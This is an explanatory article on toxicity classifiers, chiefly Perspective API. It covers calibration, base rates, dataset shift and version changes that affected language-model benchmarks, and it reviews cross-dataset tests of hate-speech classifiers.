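# Toxicity classifiers across online communities, and their use as filters and rewards for language models

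## What a toxicity score is and what it means for it to transfer

A toxicity classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a toxicity score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely people are to find the text rude, insulting or hateful. News sites and social platforms use these scores to sort comments for their moderators. Social scientists use them to count abuse in collections too large to read, and developers of language models use them to clean training text and grade their models' output. The best-known classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 and plans to shut down at the end of 2026.

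Every toxicity score is based on ratings that particular people gave to particular texts, often comments from one or two websites. People then apply the score to other forums, other dialects, and chatbot output. A score transfers to the extent that it stays accurate and keeps its meaning for texts other than those in its training data, or for judges other than the people who rated them.

### How raters' judgements become a score

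*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes each step of building a classifier for personal attacks on English Wikipedia. The work was part of the collaboration that led to Perspective API. The researchers began with 63 million comments from the talk pages where editors discuss articles and each other. Raters found attacks in only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments, which left few examples for a model to learn from. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, all written around the time of the block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. Attacks made up 11.7% of the combined data, about thirteen times their share of the random sample.

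At least ten crowd workers labelled each comment. They often disagreed, and the label recorded the share who called the comment an attack, so seven of ten gave a label of 0.7. A model then learned to predict that share from the short strings of characters in the comment. Models trained on these shares did better than models trained on majority votes, even at predicting the majority vote. Judged against labels from new raters, the final model did better than the pooled judgement of three people. Perspective's training labels have the same form. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), a comment that six of ten raters find toxic is labelled 0.6.

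To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to pick a threshold, the score above which a text counts as toxic. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425 because the number of wrong flags there equalled the number of missed attacks. At this threshold, on randomly drawn comments, 63% of the flags were right and the classifier found 63% of the attacks. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless comments that it flagged, was 0.34%. Others use 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8. Some tune the threshold on texts that people have labelled for the purpose, as *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) did, but many never report how they chose it. In small samples, the choice can decide the result. *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) counted toxic tweets sent to one candidate in the 2017 British election and found ten above 0.7 and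 two above 0.8.

A toxicity score can be read as a probability, without a threshold, only if it is calibrated, meaning for example that about 70% of all texts with a score of 0.7 are toxic according to the people whose judgement counts. A score that predicts the share of raters who find a comment toxic may not be calibrated in this sense. If 60% of all possible raters find a comment toxic, a majority of a large panel will almost always label it toxic, so the correct predicted share is 0.6 but the probability of a toxic majority label is close to 1.

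Vidgen and colleagues checked Perspective's calibration on 1,000 tweets to British candidates, drawn equally from every band of scores and each labelled by five trained annotators. At a score of about 0.7, the probability that a majority of annotators found a tweet toxic was about 0.2. But in roughly nine of ten pairs of one toxic and one harmless tweet, the toxic tweet had the higher score. Perspective's ranking therefore transferred to British political tweets, but its calibration did not. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point to a likely reason in Jigsaw's technical documentation. Jigsaw normalises the scores on a set of comments of which half are toxic, a mixture that no real forum resembles.

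### Toxicity, insult and hate speech

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. This broad definition includes comments that attack nobody, such as "Shut this damn thread down, it's a waste of everyone's time" (an invented example).

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) defined an insult for its raters as an insulting, inflammatory or negative comment towards a person or a group. One example is "Stop spewing rubbish, fool", from a Nigerian sample that Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew from the tweets of a single day in September 2022 for *HateDay*. Hate speech is narrower because it attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. *HateDay* gives the example "Venezuelans are useless", translated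 from Spanish. Its only rude word is the judgement itself, so a classifier that relies on swearing may well miss it.

The boundaries between these terms are not fixed. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, reviewed 140 publications and found no common definition of toxic content. Tonneau and colleagues count the tweet "Greens are vermin" as hateful, but one list of protected characteristics in the review includes race and disability and not political belief, so under that list the tweet is an insult. Political groups were the target of 66% of the hate in the German sample, so the label for most of it depends on which definition is used.

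Perspective returns separate scores for insults, threats and attacks on identity, but Hartmann and colleagues found that later work mostly keeps only the toxicity score, and some of it treats that score as a measure of hate speech. Insults and swearing are far more common than hate, so a search for hate speech that uses a general toxicity score will also return many insults. In *HateDay*, 0.7% of tweets were hateful on average, and offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as frequent, depending on the language.

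### Three ways in which a new community can differ

A new community may differ in its vocabulary and topics. This difference is called covariate shift if the distribution of the inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not (*Shift Happens*, 2021). For example, a misspelt slur is as hateful as the standard spelling, but a classifier may not recognise it if the misspelling wasn't in its training data. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) cites an analysis in which rare and unknown words appeared in 30% of the missed cases on Wikipedia and 43% on Twitter. The solution is to train the model on more labelled text from the new community so that it can learn the community's words.

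Covariate shift can also upset calibration, even when every text keeps the same label. Suppose a classifier gives 0.6 both to mild insults, which are labeled toxic, and to posts swearing at the weather, which are not. If most texts with that score were insults on the old site but are about the weather on the new one, a smaller share of the texts scored 0.6 will be toxic on the new site. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, derive the general result that a fixed relation between texts and labels does not guarantee a fixed relation between scores and labels.

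A community may instead differ in its base rate, the share of its texts that its members would call toxic. Wu and Resnick had crowd workers label comments on news topics, used the labels to correct Perspective's scores, and estimated that 7.75% of such comments on Reddit were toxic in 2022, against 9.39% on Twitter and 12.93% on YouTube. If only the base rate differs, one can correct the scores with arithmetic, without retraining the classifier.

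Finally, the right label for the same text may change, which is called concept shift. On a forum for fighting games, "I'm going to destroy you tonight" can be an invitation to play, but under a stranger's family photo it is a threat. The label can also depend on the written rules of a subreddit (a topic community on Reddit) or on who is speaking, as when members of a group reclaim a slur for use among themselves. Code words are another example. Yin and Zubiaga mention "Skype" and "banana", which some users use as slurs and everyone else uses in their ordinary sense.

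Judgements of toxicity vary between people as well as between communities. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Even trained annotators with the same instructions can disagree. The five who labelled the British tweets all had the same one-sentence definition, but one found 12 toxic tweets in the sample of 1,000 and another found 103. Fixing concept shift therefore requires deciding whose judgement counts before collecting new labels. Where the label depends on the speaker or the previous message, the classifier also needs that information as input.

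### What the base rate does to a classifier's flags

Take a classifier that catches 90% of toxic texts and flags 5% of harmless ones, and let it read 10,000 texts in three communities.

| Base rate | Toxic texts | Toxic texts caught | Harmless texts | Harmless texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 5,000 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,000 | 450 | 67% |
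| 1% | 100 | 90 | 9,900 | 495 | 15% |

The classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 5% of harmless texts in every community. In the last community, however, harmless texts outnumber toxic ones by 99 to 1, so a moderator who removed every flagged text there would delete more than five harmless texts for each toxic one.

The Wikipedia classifier shows why a low false positive rate matters so much. It wrongly flags only 0.34% of harmless comments, and on pages where about 0.9% of comments are attacks, 63% of its flags are correct. If it had the same false positive and false negative rates on a forum where 0.1% of comments are attacks, only about 16% of its flags would be correct.

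When abuse is rare, a smaller share of a classifier's flags are right, and test sets with plenty of abuse hide this effect. Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available models on existing academic datasets and on a random sample of tweets. Average precision, which summarises the share of flags that are right across thresholds from strict to lenient, was 40% on the academic data and 9.4% on the random tweets. Rarity explains only part of that drop. The models also misclassified offensive tweets as hateful, and the random sample included targets of hate that the academic datasets under-represent.

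### Correcting a score for a new base rate

The correction is easiest in odds. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, that is 0.9 divided by 0.1. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a text is toxic are the product of two factors. One is how much more often this kind of text occurs among toxic texts than among harmless ones. The other is the odds of toxicity in the community as a whole, b/(1 − b), where b is the base rate. If only the base rate changes, from b to b′, the evidence from the text stays as it was, and it is enough to exchange the second factor:

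new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] ÷ [b/(1 − b)]

Suppose a classifier is calibrated on balanced data, where the base rate b is 0.5 and its odds are 1. In a new community with a base rate of 1%, the odds are 1/99. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 on the balanced data, which become 9/99 in the new community, or about 0.09. That is a probability of about 0.08. A text would need an original score of 0.99 to have an even chance of being toxic in the new community.

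The formula requires two conditions. First, the original score must be calibrated, because the correction carries over any error. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which treats the same problem for medical tests, notes that the error stays the same size in log-odds but may grow or shrink as a probability. For example, a text that should have scored 0.9 but scored 0.95 ends up at 0.16 instead of 0.08. Second, the mix of texts within each class must stay the same, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) assumes in the first line of its derivation. The new community may contain fewer toxic texts, but they must be of the same kinds and in the same proportions. This is doubtful for toxicity, because raters read a text and then judge it, and a new topic can change both the texts and the share of toxic ones.

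A wrong assumption about the kind of shift can produce a large error in the estimated base rate, especially when the classifier is weak. Wu and Resnick simulated collections of 20,000 texts with known base rates. In one simulation, the base rate rose from 20% to 60% while the texts within each class stayed the same. With a weak classifier, a method that assumed a fixed calibration curve estimated the new base rate at 24%. In another simulation, the calibration curve stayed fixed, and a method that assumed the texts within each class stayed the same estimated 98% when the true rate was 33%. With a strong classifier, the same two mistakes gave estimates of 53% and 63%, and the true rate was about 60% in both cases.

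The British tweets provide a rough check of the formula. Starting from balanced data, it lowers a score of 0.7 to 0.2 if about 10% of the tweets are toxic. The true share was probably well below 10%, because no annotator called more than 103 of the 1,000 sampled tweets toxic, even though the sample held as many high-scoring tweets as low-scoring ones. If the true share was 3%, the formula would give 0.07, which is too low, so something besides the base rate had probably changed, or the scores were not calibrated to begin with.

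The formula cannot correct for concept shift, because it multiplies the odds of every text by the same number and so never changes their order. Suppose the invitation on the gaming forum and a real threat both score 0.9. At a base rate of 1%, the formula lowers both to 0.08, and no other base rate would separate them. Fitting a new calibration curve to local labels has the same limit, because it replaces each score with the average label of all the texts that share it. That average may be correct for the group while being wrong for both the invitation and the threat.

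### Filter, reward and measure

Developers of language models use toxicity scores as filters, as rewards and as measures, and a wrong score does different damage in each role. A training-data filter removes texts above a threshold before training starts. If it wrongly removes harmless texts in some dialect, the model learns less of that dialect, and nobody is notified of the removal or able to contest it. An output filter blocks or replaces a finished reply, so a false positive denies a user an answer and a miss shows them toxic text. A reward is the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. Because training favours whatever scores well, a classifier error that was rare in forum comments may become common in the model's output. A score used as a measure changes no text, but it can produce a false finding about which model is safer. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box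 APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports the results of rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing language models, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 unchanged prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and some 200 went the other way. In their survey of 241 papers, Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 that filtered training data with Perspective and 61 that evaluated language models with it. They argue that when the same classifier is used for both, the evaluation cannot reveal what the filter wrongly removed.

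## Perspective API: one score for many websites

Jigsaw built Perspective API for comment sections, working with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team. The project grew out of the work with Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, on attacks in Wikipedia comments. Much of the labelled data is public. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists about 160,000 Wikipedia comments, which 5,000 crowd workers rated for toxicity, and about two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) reports that the training data also included comments from the New York Times. Many of the ratings behind the score are therefore of arguments among Wikipedia editors about articles or among readers about the news.

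The 2017 launch was well timed, because platforms were under pressure over harassment campaigns and a new German law required them to remove clearly illegal content. Hartmann and colleagues also attribute the service's adoption to its price and convenience. It was free, returned a score in about a tenth of a second and accepted raw text. The New York Times, Vox Media and the commenting company OpenWeb adopted it, and at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. It eventually covered 18 languages, with 38 million training records.

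Researchers also adopted Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers for their survey by searching three bibliographic databases and following up citations. Of these, 83 tested Perspective (usually as a baseline for a new classifier), 61 evaluated language models, 50 used Perspective to measure online discussion, 29 filtered training data, and 18 criticised the tool itself. The category counts are less certain than the total, because one author assigned the categories by hand and a language model used to check them agreed in about 80% of cases.

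In 140 of the 241 papers, then, the score was a tool for studying something else. The 83 tests are less reassuring than their number suggests. If a benchmark is labeled for hate speech, the score may agree poorly with the labels only because hate speech differs from toxicity. Toxicity labels usually come from Jigsaw's own rating scheme, so good agreement shows that the model learned the scheme, but not whether the scheme suits another community.

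### How the design limits transfer

Perspective scores each text without information about the speaker, the person addressed or the previous message, so a threat under a family photo gets the same score as the same words on a gaming forum. It also reads only the first 501 characters, so a long post that turns abusive at the end may get a low score. Hartmann and colleagues found this limit in a study of a cybercrime forum, not in Jigsaw's documentation.

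Most classifiers of the time judged each text without its context, and Jigsaw had some evidence that adding context would not help. In a study with the Athens University of Economics and Business, its researchers found that the conversation around a comment could change how raters judged it, but that giving classifiers this context did not make them more accurate.

The instructions for raters also differ from the public definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave the discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, under the instructions either one was in effect enough. When strangers comment under a news article, the two conditions probably coincide most of the time. But a group of friends might greet each other with "evening, you useless clown" (an invented example), which is rude but unlikely to make any of them leave. Raters who followed the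 instructions could label the greeting toxic, although the published definition excludes it.

The link between toxicity and leaving is uncertain too. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent on the platform. This suggests that the same comment drives some readers away and holds the attention of others, and that its effect therefore depends on the audience as well as the words. The experiment does not refute the definition, because people can leave a discussion and stay on the platform.

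Jigsaw retrained the model without showing users version numbers. Some retraining was necessary because slurs and code words change, but users could not request an earlier version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group and warned that it could not announce them all. Two scores from different years may therefore come from different models, and a researcher who has only the scores cannot tell whether they do.

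### Whether the scores are calibrated

Published descriptions of the score seem to contradict each other. Nogara and colleagues call it the estimated probability that people will perceive a comment as toxic, but they also say it has no meaning in absolute terms. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues also read it as a probability in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. Hartmann and colleagues say it is not calibrated to any real-world quantity, including agreement among raters.

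Most of the conflict can be resolved by specifying which texts the probability refers to. On the half-toxic dataset that Jigsaw uses for normalisation, a comment with a score of 0.9 may well have a 90% chance of being toxic, but the chance is different elsewhere. Wu and Resnick estimated a base rate of 7.75% for Reddit. At that rate, the formula from the previous section gives the same comment a 43% chance of being toxic, if only the base rate differs. One paper can therefore be right that the score is a probability on the balanced dataset, while another is right that it is not a probability on any real forum. The low probabilities measured on British political tweets are consistent with this explanation.

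Even if the model accurately predicts the share of raters who would call a comment toxic, normalisation rescales its output, so a final score of 0.6 may not mean that six in ten raters would do so.

The rescaling doesn't affect a moderator who uses the scores to sort comments on one site, as long as it keeps them in the same order, but it does affect a researcher who counts the comments above 0.7 on two sites and reports the gap as a difference in toxicity.

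### Incivility in Congress and on the news

Political scientists have used Perspective to study incivility, which overlaps with toxicity but is a different concept. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) applied a classifier to all 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress since 2009 and reported a 23% rise in incivility over a decade. Hartmann and colleagues list this paper among those that use the toxicity score to measure another concept without acknowledging the mismatch.

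They also cite Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), who compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human coders' judgements of political incivility. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are right and the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier finds. If the two shares are equal, an F1 of 0.33 means that each is about a third. The Wikipedia classifier reached 63% on both.

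An F1 this low makes the flags a poor guide to which tweets are uncivil, but the cause can't be determined from F1 alone. Perspective may be measuring something other than incivility, or uncivil tweets may be so rare that wrong flags outnumber right ones. For example, the hypothetical classifier in the previous section's table has an F1 of only 0.26 at a base rate of 1%. The upward trend that Frimer and colleagues found could be real despite many wrong flags if the errors stayed the same from year to year, but politicians' topics change, and the errors may change with them.

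An earlier test on television news also suggests that the concepts differ. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) concluded that toxicity models such as Perspective are inadequate for analysing incivility in news. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the researchers took 51 transcripts from PBS NewsHour, The Rachel Maddow Show and Hannity, and annotators rated passages from 1 to 10 on scales such as polite to rude and calm to agitated. Perspective's scores did not distinguish between the lower levels of incivility. One plausible reason is that guests on a news programme can be hostile or quarrelsome without using rude words.

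### German tweets and a Hindi insult

In the German case, the score changed although the meaning of the text stayed roughly the same. Nogara and colleagues scored about 2.7 million random tweets from eleven European countries and then a second collection about COVID-19 vaccines.

| Texts | Median toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Random tweets from Austria, Germany and Switzerland | 0.075 |
| Random tweets from eight other European countries | 0.023 |
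| German tweets about vaccines | 0.132 |
| Italian tweets about vaccines | 0.026 |
| German tweets about vaccines, machine-translated into English | 0.012 |

The English translations of the German tweets did not score high, as they should have if German speakers were ruder about vaccines. But machine translation could have lowered the scores by dropping swearwords and slang. To check this, the researchers translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English, and the German versions again scored higher. German summaries of random Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, though the summaries should contain hardly any abuse in either language.

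The pattern of the scores points to a fault in the model. Scores in the other countries formed a smooth curve, but in the German-speaking countries more than a tenth of all scores fell on a handful of exact values, identical to eight decimal places. Umlauts did not explain these spikes, and neither did particular words, since two classifiers trained to recognise the affected tweets by their vocabulary did no better than chance.

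In a sample of 10,000 vaccine tweets, a moderation rule that removed everything scoring above 0.7 would have deleted ten times more tweets in German than in English translation. Nogara and colleagues collected no human labels, so their comparison cannot establish how far the German scores are too high or the English ones too low, but it does show that one threshold treats the two languages differently. This also casts doubt on comparisons between countries, such as a study of Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory that found German messages more toxic than English ones.

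However, Perspective performed almost as well in German as a classifier that Wich and colleagues built specially for German Telegram messages. Nogara and colleagues cite an F1 of 54.75% for that classifier and 53.50% for Perspective.

Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. These figures come from a single pair of sentences in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Baker and colleagues, 2021). Both sentences end in "let it go!", and one begins with the Hindi word in Latin letters, the other with its English equivalent. The pair shows that Perspective could miss a severe insult entirely, but not how often this happens.

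In the same paper's main experiment, Ghosh and colleagues took 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines, and listed the words unusually common in each country's high-scoring tweets. A word can be on this list without affecting the score, because people often use insults that the model doesn't detect alongside ones that it does. The researchers therefore replaced "person" with each word in 33 template sentences, such as "I really dislike person", and recorded how the score changed. They sorted the words into four groups by the pattern of these changes and asked 25 raters from each country how offensive the words were.

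In India, words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised the score, although local raters found this group of words no more offensive than the words that barely changed the score. "Presstitute", an Indian slur for journalists, belonged to a group of words that Indian raters found offensive, but the model had only a weak signal of its toxicity. More labelled text from India could teach a model such words.

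The Nigerian raters found a group of words that included "feminist", "junkie" and "maggot" slightly more offensive than the group the researchers had expected to be worse. Outsiders' guesses about which words offend a community can be wrong, just as a classifier's scores can.

### What retraining did to published results

RealToxicityPrompts took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, split each into a prompt and a continuation, and scored both with Perspective API before September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023 and report that the number of toxic prompts, those scoring above 0.5, fell by 49%. However, the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46%.

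Many of the new scores look like corrections. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club named after a cement company, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one that began "Arthropods are invertebrate animals" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores for several prompts with obscenities inside unusual compound words rose from below 0.2 to above 0.5.

The fall probably also overstates how much scores changed on ordinary text. The dataset contains 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the old model's score range. Because high scores are rare on the web, this sampling method picks up unusually many harmless texts that the old model happened to score too high. A better model would lower many of those scores even if it scored the average web page much as before.

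Even when a change to Perspective API makes its scores more accurate, new results are no longer comparable with older ones. HELM, a benchmark that compares language models on many tasks, added models over time and kept the toxicity results each received on entry. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs of all 37 models in April 2023. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd. The least toxic models hardly moved, so the new scores would have made little difference to someone choosing among the top few. But HELM was less than six months old at the time, and its older and newer toxicity results were already not comparable.

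The same effect can make a new model seem safer than an older one. One common measure is the highest score among a model's 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Pozzobon reports in a summary of the work that rescoring alone lowered this number for GPT-3 on toxic prompts from 0.75 to 0.62. Anyone who compared a new model that scored 0.62 in 2023 with GPT-3's published 0.75 would have thought the new model safer, although the two were equally toxic by 2023 scoring.

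### Openness and closure

Researchers know so much about Perspective's faults partly because Jigsaw made them easier to study. It published model cards (short documents on a model's intended use and performance), advice on thresholds, part of the architecture and large labelled datasets. It also published its finding that harmless sentences could score as toxic because they named an identity, and then ran a public competition on the problem. Google researchers were among those who found the errors involving India.

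Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that there is no comparable record for closed competitors, and they warn against treating the amount of criticism as evidence that Perspective was worse. On representative tweets, Perspective did better than academic hate speech models, though poorly in absolute terms. The alternatives share several of its weaknesses. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but it has thirteen fixed categories, and OpenAI may change the model behind its single "latest" label. Detoxify is open, so users can keep a fixed copy, but it was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and covers only seven languages. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

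According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool. It will not help users move to another service. After the closure, nobody will be able to use Perspective to score new text or to rescore an old model's output for a fair comparison with a new model's.

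To preserve some basis for comparison, Hartmann and colleagues ran Perspective on 77 public datasets between May and August 2026 and released the scores for 5.9 million texts. Each record has six scores, for toxicity and five narrower attributes, and the time of the query, the nearest available substitute for a version number. The archive contains identifiers instead of the texts, so users must fetch the texts from the original datasets, and some posts may have disappeared. Developers of a new classifier can use the archive to compare their scores with Perspective's on the same texts, but they can't use it to recover the scores that earlier versions of Perspective returned.

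Hartmann and colleagues have also asked Jigsaw to release the models for each language and the guidelines for raters. Without these, outsiders can measure a disparity between dialects or languages, but they cannot tell whether it came from the raters, their instructions or the texts they rated.

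## Training on one hate-speech dataset and testing on another

Outsiders cannot retrain Perspective to see how other raters or texts would change its scores, but they can run this experiment on their own classifiers with public hate-speech datasets. A researcher trains a classifier on part of dataset A, then tests it on the rest of A and on dataset B, which other people collected and labelled. The drop in performance from A to B shows how badly the classifier transfers. Yin and Zubiaga call this cross-dataset testing. With several datasets, the results form a matrix. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) builds one for 14 languages by training a classifier on each language and testing it on all the others.

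Most of these studies report macro-averaged F1, the plain mean of the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for harmless ones, so the rare hateful class counts as much as the common harmless one. A macro F1 near 0.5 can still come from a classifier that detects no hateful texts. If 5% of the texts are hateful and a classifier labels every text harmless, its accuracy is 95% and its F1 is 0.97 on harmless texts but 0 on hateful ones, which gives a macro F1 of 0.49.

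### Swapping four datasets

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt published hate-speech classifiers and applied them to each other's data. One dataset consisted of Wikipedia comments that Wulczyn and colleagues had labelled for personal attacks. The other three were collections of tweets, one labelled for hate speech, another for racism and sexism, and the third for hate towards refugees and Muslims. The table gives the macro F1 of four of the models, with each model's result on its own dataset in bold.

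| Training data | Wikipedia attacks | Hate speech | Racism and sexism | Refugees and Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia attacks | **0.86** | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Hate speech | 0.11 | **0.70** | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Racism and sexism | 0.14 | 0.28 | **0.83** | 0.44 |
| Refugees and Muslims | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.50 | **0.81** |

The type of model made little difference. When the researchers retrained four architectures, from logistic regression to neural networks, on each dataset, results on any one dataset differed by at most seven points. They concluded that the data and the labelling criteria matter more than the architecture.

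The Twitter models had macro F1 scores of 0.11 to 0.14 on Wikipedia, where a program that flags nothing would get about 0.47. A model can score that low only if it flags most of the ordinary comments.

Gröndahl and colleagues also tested the models on tweets that raters had labelled offensive but not hateful. Four of the five models flagged between 60% and 77% of them. For the two Wikipedia models this may not be an error, since an insult can be a personal attack without being hate speech, but that explanation does not apply to the two models trained on racist and sexist tweets. The fifth model, trained on the refugee data, correctly left 89% unflagged, but only because its vocabulary was so small. On average, more than 40% of the words in each tweet were missing from its vocabulary, and unknown words made it more likely to classify a text as harmless.

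### How published scores rose above 90%

In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), Arango, Pérez and Poblete asked why published results were so good when platforms still struggled to detect hate. They examined the code of two systems with reported F1 scores of 93% and 94%. Both systems used a dataset of about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled as racist, sexist or neither. In both, information from the test tweets had leaked into training.

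The first system learned its numerical representations of words from the whole labelled dataset, including the tweets used for testing. When Arango and colleagues restricted this step to the training tweets, macro F1 fell from 93.1% to 73.1%.

The second system balanced the classes by duplicating hateful tweets, a common technique, but did so before splitting the data. Suppose there are three copies of each hateful tweet and 15% of the data goes into the test set. If one copy lands in the test set, the chance that the other two do as well is 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%. About 98% of the hateful test tweets therefore also appear in the training data, and the model could have memorised them. (Arango and colleagues use 38% in their illustration, but that is the share of all hateful tweets with copies on both sides of the split.) Duplicating the tweets after the split instead lowered macro F1 from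 94.5% to 79.6%.

The researchers then tested both systems on another collection of tweets, about immigrants and women, from a 2019 research competition called SemEval. Macro F1 was 47.5% for the first system and 47.2% for the second, which is 26 and 32 points below the corrected scores. The comparison is slightly uneven because the corrected scores come from a three-label task and the SemEval scores from a two-label task. Both systems erred mostly by missing hateful tweets, of which each found only about 13%.

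One cause was that two people had written 65% of the hateful tweets in the Waseem and Hovy data, and only eight had written all the racist ones. A classifier could do well on this data by learning to recognise these people's style and favourite subjects. The researchers estimated that just identifying the two most prolific users would give a macro F1 of 87%.

To test this explanation, Arango and colleagues split the same dataset again so that no user's tweets appeared in both the training and test sets. Macro F1 fell to 43.9% and 34.9%. The platform, labels and collection method stayed the same, so this experiment nearly isolates the effect of changing the users, although new users also bring new topics.

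They tried to fix this by limiting each Twitter user to 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets by other users from a second dataset. The two systems' F1 on SemEval's hateful tweets rose from about 21% to 52.8% and 62.3%, but this overstates the improvement, because the share of harmless tweets they flagged also rose, from 4% and 7% to 58% and 68%. Since 42% of the SemEval tweets are hateful, flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 59% on the hateful class. Macro F1, which also counts performance on harmless tweets, rose by only four and seven points.

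### A high average and a failed transfer

Macro F1 can itself be misleading when the test set mixes several kinds of abuse. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) trained a BERT-based classifier on 160,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. BERT is a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. They tested the classifier on abusive, hateful and normal tweets from a dataset by Founta and colleagues, combined with sexist and racist tweets from Waseem and Hovy. Macro F1 was 0.90, which looks like almost perfect transfer from Wikipedia to Twitter.

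| Kind of tweet | Number in the datasets | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 27,150 | 94% |
| Hateful | 4,965 | 62% |
| Sexist | 3,430 | 26% |
| Racist | 1,976 | 35% |
| Normal | 53,851 | 96% |

The classifier missed about three-quarters of the sexist tweets and two-thirds of the racist ones. These errors hardly affect macro F1, because it gives equal weight to the toxic and normal classes but not to the different kinds of toxic tweets. Abusive tweets make up 72% of the toxic class, while sexist and racist tweets together make up only 14%. If the classifier had missed every sexist and racist tweet, its macro F1 would still have been about 0.87.

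The classifier depended heavily on explicit language. It recognised all the sexist and racist tweets that a topic model had grouped under swearing and insults, but it also misclassified 74% of the normal tweets in that group, although there were very few of these. It was a reasonable choice for removing obscene abuse from Twitter but not for measuring sexism, and anyone relying on the average of 0.90 would have thought it suitable for both.

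### Separating the causes

Two datasets usually differ in several ways, so when a classifier trained on one does poorly on the other, the poor result alone doesn't show which difference caused it. The most useful studies change one thing and hold the rest constant.

The best evidence for the effect of definitions is a comparison within the Founta data. Its abusive and hateful tweets came from the same platform, collection method and labelling task, yet the Wikipedia classifier detected 94% of the abusive tweets and only 62% of the hateful ones. The definition of abusive tweets closely resembles Wikipedia's definition of toxicity, while the hateful category is narrower and concerns attacks on groups. Part of the gap may come from wording, since group hatred can be expressed politely.

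A common definition would probably not be enough, because a model may fail to learn the definition used in its own dataset. In *DefVerify*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) describe a procedure for writing out the intended definition, measuring how far a model's behaviour reflects it, and looking for the step where the two diverged. They applied it to six popular hate-speech datasets and found gaps between definition and behaviour.

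The effect of topics is easier to isolate. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko sorted the Wikipedia comments into 20 topics and found that eleven, covering 54% of the comments, were about matters such as citations, page deletions and copyright, which few people discuss on Twitter. A classifier trained only on these comments labelled many normal tweets as toxic, apparently because the harmless text in its training data was nearly always about editing an encyclopaedia.

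They then removed only the harmless comments on these topics from the full training set. Accuracy rose on every kind of tweet, including from 62% to 67% on hateful tweets and from 96% to 97% on normal ones. Changing the ratio of toxic to harmless comments had reduced one kind of error but increased the other, and tripling the amount of data at a fixed ratio had changed nothing. The topics were therefore a cause, but a modest one, since accuracy on sexist tweets rose only from 26% to 30%.

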